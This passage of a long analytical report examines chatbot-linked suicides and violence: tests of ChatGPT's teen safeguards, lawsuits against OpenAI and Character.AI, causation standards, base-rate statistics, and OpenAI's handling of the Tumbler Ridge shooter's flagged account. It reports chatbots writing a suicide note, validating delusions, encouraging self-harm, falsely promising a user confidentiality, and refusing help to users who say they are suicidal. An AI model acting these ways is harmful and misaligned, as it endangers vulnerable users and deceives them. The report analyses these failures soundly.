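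Alerts to parents worked poorly. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Two older accounts, on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks, produced four alerts in total. Common Sense Media concluded that the system probably responds to a history of worrying conversations, so it could miss a teenager's first disclosure.

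OpenAI told the group that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, which weakens the result for those accounts, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alert.

The age measures also failed in the test. Researchers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and used them as a young teenager might. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

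These results conflict with OpenAI's figures less directly than they seem to, because OpenAI measured whether the model gave the response the company wanted, while Common Sense Media also checked whether the product connected a child with somebody who could help. The group's clinicians considered many of the new responses sound, and some better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help hide an eating disorder from a parent and told the child to see a doctor. ChatGPT's wording seems to have improved more than the chance that a person would step in to help.

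OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the launch did not necessarily cause the differences. Common Sense Media tested only in the San Francisco area and did not measure how often its reviewers agreed. Its overall rating of ChatGPT went from High Risk in October 2025 to Unacceptable Risk a year later. This is poor evidence that ChatGPT got worse, because the newer rating includes mental health support, which the group had already rated as unacceptable in a separate assessment in November 2025.

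Earlier tests suggest that companies improved most on suicide and self-harm, the subjects of the families' lawsuits. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit talk of these subjects better than before, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

### Later lawsuits

Plaintiffs have since blamed ChatGPT for several other kinds of death. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court over his and his mother's deaths, separately from her estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A judge refused to pause that case in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Other cases involve Bowen Wan's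 death, which is linked to medical advice, and a mass shooting at Florida State University. Several states also sent OpenAI a joint subpoena in June, and the company promised to respond "constructively", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Florida sued that month, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of assuring the public, and parents in particular, that a harmful product was safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

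Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, routing and age prediction and had retired GPT-4o, so his case bears on whether those changes worked. According to Focal News, his family alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts that March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. If the allegations are correct, his chat log and account records could help show whether ChatGPT treated him as a child, whether it flagged his messages, and which safeguard failed.

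### When a company settles or goes bankrupt

Garcia's settlement ended the best opportunity to examine in public how Character.AI designed a service that appealed so strongly to teenagers. A bereaved parent has good reasons to settle, including avoiding years of litigation and a trial about her child's private messages. But other families and developers may never see what the company disclosed to her lawyers, whereas a PFD report is normally public.

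Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it attributed to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In American bankruptcies, lawsuits against the company normally stop, and people with claims have to join its other creditors. A family that now discovers a child's conversations may find little money left to claim and nobody at the company who can explain the records.

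Character.AI put its models, training data and users' private conversations up for sale, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had the right to collect the data. He also describes a test by consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between the two of them.

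Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, Giella reported. The company argued its privacy policy allowed the transfer. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, but the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. It said the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

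Leaving children's data out of the sale protects their privacy but could destroy evidence. If the old company deletes those accounts when it closes, it will delete the conversations of any child whose death nobody has yet connected to the service. The court could prevent this by having an independent custodian keep the records under seal for a few years and release them only to a dead child's family, a coroner or a court. That would be much less intrusive than selling them.

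Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, the most substantial change to follow Sewell's death, could also be reversed. The company adopted the ban voluntarily, so a buyer of its technology could drop it unless the terms of the sale or a law required the buyer to keep it.

### Lawsuits as a way of learning from deaths

OpenAI introduced parental controls less than six months after Adam Raine died, faster than the average English inquest, PFD report and reply, which together would take about nine and a half months. But OpenAI acted before any court had examined the evidence. It was responding to an accusation and the publicity around it, so the effectiveness of the change depended on how accurate the accusation was and how well the company understood what had gone wrong.

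This may partly explain why so many of the changes concern children. Of the eight cases in the petition to join the California lawsuits, five involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Parental controls and age prediction could not have protected the three adults. Better responses in long conversations might have, but they are harder to explain to the public and to check.

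The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. A lawyer is more likely to accept a case if the family has saved the conversations and the chatbot's replies look shocking. Someone who deleted their chats, or whom ChatGPT failed in a less obvious way, may never become a plaintiff. Lawsuits also don't show how many people a chatbot persuaded to seek help. They can uncover a serious fault, but they provide little evidence of how common it is or whether fixing it would cause other problems.

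Compulsory disclosure should make up for some of this, because a company's internal tests cover many more users than the plaintiffs. But it depends on the company searching its records honestly. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and other publishers accused the company of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Courts also routinely let companies mark internal documents as confidential, so even what an honest search finds may reach only the lawyers and experts in one case.

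The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company that monitors its users more closely will find it harder to make that argument. Plaintiffs can also cite a study like the one OpenAI conducted with MIT as proof that the company knew about a danger.

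In California, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent, but the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If the judge treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines' lawyers may be able to present parental controls to a jury as evidence that the earlier version was defective. OpenAI has made many changes despite that risk, probably because another death would harm the company far more. The risk of creating evidence may affect its written records more than its products, since employees have a reason not to write a frank review of a death if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read it.

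The state lawsuits could avoid some of these problems. An attorney general does not need a bereaved family to give up its privacy, can ask for changes that protect every user in the state, and has less reason than a family to accept a secret settlement. A settlement with a state could require OpenAI to pay for outside testing of its safeguards and publish the results, so the public could see whether the changes last.

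## Deciding how far a chatbot contributed to a death

Sophie Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue OpenAI, so a court is unlikely ever to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to her death. The case would be hard to decide because ChatGPT gave her a lot of sensible advice.

By the autumn of 2024 Rottenberg had left her job as a health policy analyst and was anxious and sleeping badly. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She also told ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. She died in February 2025. Chatterjee describes a chat log of nearly 1,800 pages, much of it about everyday matters like recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. When Rottenberg mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and advised her to see a professional, write a safety plan and call a crisis line.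 It is unclear whether she called. ChatGPT also answered her questions about medicines and doses, and eventually wrote the note she left for her parents.

Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025) that "Harry didn't kill Sophie", but that the chatbot had indulged her wish to hide how bad things were. Reiley later told Chatterjee that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have opened up more to the people around her, and might be alive. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests but overlooked her state of mind, and had never explored why she would not tell her therapist.

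Reiley and Whiteside are comparing what happened with different alternatives.

| Claim | Compared with | Rottenberg's case |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot made things worse | The same person without the chatbot | She confided in ChatGPT and hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone else |
| The chatbot failed to help | The same person with a better chatbot | ChatGPT did not assess her risk or help her find a way to tell someone |
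| The chatbot made no difference | Both | She was already ill and might have kept her thoughts secret anyway |

ChatGPT could have made Rottenberg's last months easier than they would have been without it, and still have helped her less than a better-designed chatbot would have.

Reiley's explanation is plausible, but she also describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of falling apart. Shame could have led Rottenberg both to confide in a machine and to keep quiet with everyone else. If so, she might have told nobody if she had not had the chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason, given by 62 percent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40 percent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Many therefore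 had someone they could have told, but the survey cannot establish whether they would have done so if chatbots did not exist.

There is better evidence that ChatGPT failed to help, because anyone who reads the log can see what ChatGPT left out. But experts disagree about what a good reply is. The psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

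### The legal tests

A coroner in England and Wales asks whether an act or omission probably contributed to the death in a more than minimal way. The Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*, a guide for coroners, warns against confusing the two parts of this test. The coroner must be more than 50 percent sure that the act or omission contributed, but the contribution only has to be more than minimal, which is a low threshold. For example, if a coroner is 60 percent sure that a chatbot noticeably deepened someone's hopelessness, the chatbot is a contributory cause even if a bereavement mattered far more. A 40 percent chance that the chatbot was decisive would not be enough for that finding.

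When human rights law requires the state to investigate a death, coroners may record a cause that was possible but not probable, as long as it is more than speculation. The requirement usually arises because a public body may have failed to protect the person. A private conversation with a chatbot would seldom trigger it by itself.

An omission is harder to judge than an act because the coroner has to decide what would have happened otherwise. In 2009 Carl Bibby died after an error delayed his ambulance by 26 minutes. The coroner would not let the jury consider whether the delay had contributed to his death, because five pathologists could not establish what had killed him. The High Court overturned that ruling in 2019. Dolan (2019) explains in *Cause of death, survivability and statistics* that a jury can decide whether earlier help would have saved someone even if the exact medical cause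 of death is unknown.

The court also held that survival statistics alone are not enough. An expert had cited a study in which 80 percent of comparable patients survived, but he had also considered Bibby's own condition and the post-mortem findings. By the same reasoning, showing that most people who call a crisis line survive would not prove that a better chatbot would have saved Rottenberg. A coroner would need evidence about her, such as whether she had acted on similar advice before.

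In California, where the Raines and many other families are suing OpenAI, a jury decides whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as something that, in a reasonable person's view, helped to bring the harm about. A remote or trivial factor does not qualify, but a substantial one need not be the only cause. The instruction normally includes the "but-for" test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for independent causes that were each enough to produce the harm. The company wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

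"Conduct" here means the wrongful act or the defect that the family alleges. Adam Raine's parents therefore have to prove that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had not had the faults they describe, not that he would have lived if he had never used it. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI points out that Adam told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. This is relevant to whether he would have died anyway, but most people who have suicidal thoughts do not kill themselves, so his earlier risk does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

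American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the link between someone's negligence and the death. *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (Long, 2019) describes a long reluctance to let relatives recover damages. According to *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018), about half the states still had the traditional rule in 2018, while others had made exceptions for doctors or dropped it.

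In June 2025, Nevada's supreme court rejected the "suicide rule" for medical malpractice (Bergquist, 2025, *BOURNE VS. VALDES, M.D., 141 Nev. Adv. Op. 30 (June 12, 2025)*). A negligent doctor in Nevada may be liable if the patient's suicide was a foreseeable result of the negligence, according to the opinion quoted in *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule"* (2025). Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, and the ruling does not decide what a chatbot company owes its users. But if other courts apply the same test to chatbots, the chat log will be central evidence. A company will find it hard to call a suicide unforeseeable if the user had discussed it with the chatbot for months and the company's software had flagged the messages.

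### Why counting deaths does not settle the question

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and they die by suicide at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the American rate. Then 14,000 users will die by suicide every year even if the chatbot has no effect. Some of them will have discussed suicide with it shortly beforehand, and their families will find the conversations.

Now suppose the chatbot raises the suicide rate by 1 percent, causing 140 more deaths a year. Nobody would notice them in the total, because chance alone typically moves a count of 14,000 by about 118 (its square root) in either direction. The underlying rate changes too. The American suicide rate rose by 37 percent between 2000 and 2018, according to figures cited by Varadarajan and colleagues. That is about 1.8 percent a year, which would add roughly 250 deaths each year to a total of 14,000.

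The effect of a chatbot that prevented 140 deaths a year would be equally hard to detect, as would the effect of one that caused 700 deaths and prevented 840. Comparing users with other people would not solve the problem, because people who are lonely or unwell may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

If researchers could measure the effect, they would express it as a relative risk (RR), the users' risk of suicide divided by the risk the same people would have had without the chatbot. The share of users' suicides that the chatbot accounts for is called the attributable fraction:

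(RR − 1) / RR

In the example, RR is 1.01, so the fraction is 0.01 / 1.01, or just under 1 percent. This matches the 140 additional deaths out of 14,140. If the chatbot doubled the risk, the fraction would be one half.

This fraction can be lower than the probability that the chatbot contributed to any one death, so a family does not necessarily need a relative risk above 2 to win. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained why in the late 1980s. The formula counts only the additional deaths during the period studied and leaves out deaths that the exposure brought forward within that period. Suppose the chatbot causes the 140 additional deaths and also hastens by a few months the deaths of 700 people who would otherwise have died later the same year. The annual total is still 14,140 and the attributable fraction is still 1 percent, but the chatbot contributed to 840 deaths,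 or about 6 percent.

Deaths that the chatbot prevents can hide its contribution in a similar way. If it caused 440 deaths and prevented 300, the total would again rise by 140, even though the chatbot would have caused about 3 percent of the deaths that occurred. The fraction is also an average over everybody who used the chatbot, including people who only asked it for recipes, so it is weak evidence about a person who confided in it every night.

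### What OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure measures

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Chatterjee calculates that, with 900 million users, this is 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially. Such conversations are so rare that a small change in how the company measures them can greatly alter the result, and the company has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give the number of people affected in a year, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses the weekly figure to estimate the number of such conversations on all the main chatbots in the United States. This assumes that people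 use other chatbots the way they use ChatGPT, and any error in that assumption matters more as OpenAI's share of users falls.

The figure also does not measure whether ChatGPT's replies helped or harmed anyone, or how many of these people died. If it applied to the chatbot with 100 million users, each week 150,000 of them would have such a conversation and about 270 would die by suicide. Even if every person who died had discussed suicide with the chatbot that week, more than 99.8 percent of those who did would survive the week. A conversation about suicide is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death. Any safeguard that responds to such conversations will also affect hundreds of living users for each person who dies.

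### Examining a single death

Investigators who want to know why a person died by suicide can carry out a psychological autopsy. They interview relatives, friends and clinicians, and read medical and other records, to reconstruct the person's circumstances and state of mind. This can reveal an illness, a debt or a break-up that the person never mentioned to a chatbot. But the people interviewed know how the person died, which can affect what they remember, and they can report only what they knew. Interviews with Rottenberg's parents, best friend and therapist would have missed her suicidal thoughts. Her chat log records them, although it contains only what she chose to tell Harry.

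Published accounts rarely combine the two kinds of evidence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. More than half of the classifiable articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one in 61 relied on police or medical records.

Drug-safety specialists face a similar problem when a patient becomes ill after taking a medicine, and they use graded scales to judge whether the medicine was responsible. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* describes one of the most common, the Naranjo scale. Its ten questions include whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it stopped when they stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed, and whether something else could explain it. Specialists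 add up the points and classify the drug as a definite cause at 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less.

Nobody can see whether a person who has died would have recovered after giving up a chatbot, and a suicide nearly always has another possible explanation. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* describes a second scale, from the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre, on which a link is "possible" if the sequence of events is reasonable but other causes could also explain what happened. Most chatbot deaths would probably get that rating, so the scale would do little to distinguish them. Recording a death as "unassessable" when the chat log is missing would still be useful, because a reader might otherwise mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that the chatbot was harmless.

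The scales would also need to define dose differently for chatbots. A larger dose of a drug usually has a stronger effect, but Varadarajan and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how often it behaved in harmful ways, such as discouraging them from talking to others. An investigator should therefore probably measure dose by counting harmful replies instead of hours spent with the chatbot.

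The order of events in the chat log can rule some explanations out. If a person mentioned suicidal thoughts in the first conversation, the chatbot did not introduce the idea. If the thoughts became more specific only after weeks of replies that agreed with the person's hopelessness, a contribution is more plausible. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) systematically examines the order of messages in the logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, labelling each message and tracking which kinds followed which. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but encouraged self-harm in a small number of cases. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

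*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk usually builds up over days or weeks, so an investigator should not expect to find one fatal message. The order of messages does not prove what caused what, because someone whose illness is getting worse will write different things and receive different replies. Logs also cannot show whether Rottenberg would have told her therapist if she had not had Harry.

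A less established method is to replay part of the log to see how the model would respond again. It could work like this:

1. The investigator restores the original conditions as closely as possible, including the model version, the developer's standing instructions and any memory of earlier chats.
2. The model receives the conversation up to a chosen message and generates, say, 100 replies, because it may answer differently each time.
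3. The investigator repeats this with the developer's current model.
4. Clinicians rate all the replies without knowing which model produced them.

If 60 of the old model's 100 replies are unsafe, the reply the person received was typical, and other users probably received similar ones. If only one is unsafe, the reply was a rare failure, though such failures can still reach many people when millions use the product. If the current model gives five unsafe replies where the old one gave 60, it is a large improvement but still needs work. OpenAI made a similar comparison using its own test conversations, and experts judged that GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

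Replaying a logged conversation can show how the chatbot tends to respond, but not whether the person would have lived had the chatbot replied differently. The person might have answered a different reply with a different message, and the rest of the log would no longer apply. An outside investigator would also need the developer's help to run a retired model. Testing through the interface that programmers use may not reproduce what an ordinary user saw. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference.

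### Benefits and harms among living users

Some chatbots built for therapy seem to help, and *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* reports that early randomised trials found significant reductions in symptoms. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. On average their symptoms fell substantially within ten weeks, although the researchers classed 57 percent as not responding to treatment. The study had no comparison group, and people who seek help when they feel at their worst often improve anyway. Trials of therapy chatbots also tend to exclude people at high risk, so they provide little evidence about how ChatGPT affects someone who is suicidal.

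Varadarajan and colleagues come closer to addressing that question. About half of their 202 participants had had suicidal thoughts or wished they were dead in the past year. Of all participants, 75 percent said their conversations with AI were often helpful or a relief, and 3 percent said they were often harmful. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported much the same benefits as the others but more harm, more reliance on AI and more shame.

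The survey also asked whether a chatbot had ever normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. More than half of participants said yes. The share was 44 percent among people who had not actively thought of killing themselves, 67 percent among those who had, and 90 percent among the 21 who had recently been in a psychiatric hospital. The chatbots may have responded worst to the most unwell people, or those people may have raised subjects that drew worse replies. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right, and it could not include anyone who had died.

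In a result especially relevant to Rottenberg, nearly nine in ten participants had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, but those who received it more often were no more likely to contact a professional. Participants who received a suggestion to talk to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These findings are only correlational, but they make OpenAI's count of more than 100 suggestions to Adam Raine less reassuring, because the number of times a chatbot recommends help is a poor measure of whether it gets anyone to help.

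Other studies describe harm in more detail but do not establish how common it is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew, four of which described a suicide. Raters identified apparent delusions in 102 accounts, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the study could not measure how many users were unharmed. In a larger survey of 3,466 American adolescents, cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is alarming if their accounts are accurate, but researchers would need the chat logs to check.

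Chatbots can also fail people by becoming less engaged. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a model seemed to withdraw as test conversations included more signs of risk.

These studies suggest that most people who confide in a chatbot find it helpful, and that the harm falls mainly on those who are already most unwell. Suicides are concentrated among the same people. Chatbots could therefore be good for the average user and still increase the number of suicides. They could also reduce it by helping some people through a crisis, and nobody has measured which they do.

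### Acting without proof of cause

A developer can fix a fault without first establishing how far it contributed to a death. Coroners in England and Wales can similarly warn about a danger that did not cause the death under investigation. If a model will write a farewell note for a suicidal person, the developer can reproduce the fault, see that other users are exposed to it and correct it without knowing whether the note made any difference to Rottenberg. As the base-rate example shows, death counts might never provide proof, and users would remain exposed while the developer waited for it.

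This argument is strongest when the change removes something that helps nobody. But a company frightened by a death may make much broader changes, and these can harm people investigators never hear about. *The Goldilocks Zone* gives an example in which an older version of ChatGPT offered less help to the user in greater need. When a user felt depressed and asked how to think more positively, it offered a detailed plan based on established treatments. When the researchers changed "depressed" to "suicidal", it replied that it was not equipped to help and told the user to contact someone else.

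Such a refusal may itself be dangerous. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. The audit is far too small to show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test refusals as carefully as other replies.

Lawsuits could also lead AI developers to avoid people at high risk of suicide. Dillbary and colleagues compared American states from 1981 to 2013 and found that suicides rose by 12.8 percent where psychiatrists, but not other doctors, could be liable for a patient's suicide. They suspect that some psychiatrists responded by avoiding high-risk patients. States differ in many other ways, so the law may not explain the whole increase. An AI developer could avoid such people even more easily, by training its model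 to end the conversation.

People at risk may also dislike the safeguards that others want for them. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The closer participants had been to suicide, the less they favoured crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued conversation. An immediate connection to a person was the first choice of 22 percent and the last choice of 25 percent. A handover might still save someone who dislikes it, but a safeguard cannot help people who have stopped using the product to avoid it.

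These objections are good reasons to be careful with blanket refusals and automatic alerts, but they don't justify leaving a specific dangerous reply in place. The more a change restricts or exposes other users, the more evidence a developer should have that it works.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, falls between these extremes. It lets users choose someone for the company to notify if trained staff see a serious risk of suicide. The contact has to agree in advance and does not receive the conversation. This protects privacy better than an alert the user never agreed to, but it depends on people being willing to name someone, and Rottenberg might never have turned it on. Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Chatterjee that a user could also switch to another account, or feel worse if the chosen person declined.

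Developers could test such measures before relying on them. A company could randomly assign users in distress to one of two replies that clinicians consider safe, such as a crisis number alone or the same number with help writing a message to a friend. It could then ask whether they had contacted anyone. Suicide is too rare for most trials to measure, but contact with another person is common enough to count. A trial would also show whether the link Varadarajan and colleagues found is causal. OpenAI told Chatterjee that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption", but it did not disclose how many people had signed up or how often it had sent a notification.

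## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and warning signs the company already held

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users choose who is told that they may be suicidal, but OpenAI decides whether to tell the police when a user might hurt somebody else. In June 2025 it decided not to report a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 that user, aged 18, killed eight people and injured 27, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). She killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and died by suicide.

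The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are mainly about what a chatbot wrote, but the Tumbler Ridge case is also about what OpenAI's staff read eight months before the shooting.

### From the ban to the disclosure

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and staff reviewed it for violations of the company's rules. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI banned the account.

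O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company made no referral because staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for one. But the province says the same material contained "explicit, flagged threats" by the shooter, according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

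After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to detect it, and the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban alone does little to protect the people a user might hurt, because the user can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and nobody outside the company learns about the risk.

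OpenAI disclosed what it knew in stages:

- **11 February 2026:** OpenAI met British Columbia officials, who say it did not mention the flagged account.
- **12 February:** It asked the officials to connect it with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*.
- **Later in February:** The *Wall Street Journal* reported the staff's debate, and OpenAI confirmed the ban.
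- **24 February:** Federal ministers questioned the company.
- **26 February:** O'Leary's letter explained the decision and disclosed that OpenAI had given the police the second account.

A company may have good reason to tell the police before it tells politicians, but if the province's account is right, OpenAI was still looking for a police contact two days after the shooting.

### The apology and the new threshold

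In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

By then OpenAI had changed its rule for referring users to the police. In August 2025 it had said it might refer a user if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to the technology news site Futurism. The newer rule still requires the risk to be imminent and credible, but the user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

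The shooting may not have caused that change. In a letter written 16 days afterwards, O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago". If OpenAI had relaxed the rule before February, it could have applied the new version to recently banned accounts and perhaps found this one. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had tried. A developer that lowers its threshold should review at least its most serious recent bans, since it already holds the records and has just decided that its old standard missed dangerous people.

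The letter also made four commitments that do respond to the shooting, or to the ministers' questions about it.

| OpenAI's commitment | How somebody outside the company could check it |
|---|---|
| Keep improving the referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and be open about its reports to police | Compare the published criteria over time, and ask police what became of the referrals |
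| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | Ask the police |
| Direct users in distress to help in their own country or region | Test ChatGPT from different places |
| Get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems | Very difficult without access to OpenAI's systems |

The last commitment addresses the clearest failure in the case, and it is the hardest one for outsiders to verify.

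OpenAI has since published one figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not say how many of these referrals went to Canada, how many led the police to someone dangerous, or how many concerned people who posed no threat. Without a figure for an earlier period, nobody can tell whether the new rule increased referrals.

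In the same 30 October announcement, OpenAI described new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. The chatbot will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain signs of possible violence, and OpenAI plans to let it end conversations when a user seems fixated on violence. These limits will inconvenience some historians, teachers and reporters, though they can find the same facts elsewhere.

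### How OpenAI reviews a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, sets out the path from a message to a police referral.

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms.
2. A trained reviewer reads a flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
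3. The reviewer dismisses the case, finds a breach of the rules or passes it on for closer study. A serious breach leads to a ban, which the user can appeal.
4. For a small share of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it concludes that the risk to others is imminent and credible.

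Companies use human reviewers because software often cannot distinguish a threat from a short story or a question about the news, but the reviewers have only the conversation to go on. A teacher who heard a student say the same things could ask what the student meant, or find out whether there were guns at home. The Pulitzer Center reported that reviewers are also overstretched. In Tumbler Ridge, the lack of staff does not seem to have been decisive for the first account, because people read those conversations and argued about them, but it may have mattered for the second.

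### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Mass shootings are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag people who would never commit one. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attempt a mass attack in the next year. The software flags 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. Human reviewers then report 80 percent of the real cases to the police and clear 99 percent of the false ones.

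| Stage | Future attackers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot | 50 | About 500 million |
| Flagged by software | 45 | About 500,000 |
| Referred to police | 36 | About 5,000 |

In this example, only about one in 11,000 flagged users is a future attacker. Among those still flagged after human review, the proportion is one in 140, even though the example assumes that reviewers do their work very well. Spending ten minutes on each flagged user would take reviewers about 83,000 hours a year, the work of about 46 full-time staff.

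The company could require stronger evidence, such as a named target and a date, before referring anyone to the police. It might then refer ten of the 50 future attackers and only 100 other people. About one referral in 11 would be correct, but the police would not hear about the other 40 attackers.

I invented these rates, and "false alarm" doesn't fairly describe some of the 5,000. A few may be planning to hurt a partner or classmate, which is far more common than a mass shooting, and others may badly need help. Still, the example shows how OpenAI could have banned many users who seemed as worrying as the one in Tumbler Ridge but never attacked anybody.

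### The dispute over telling the police

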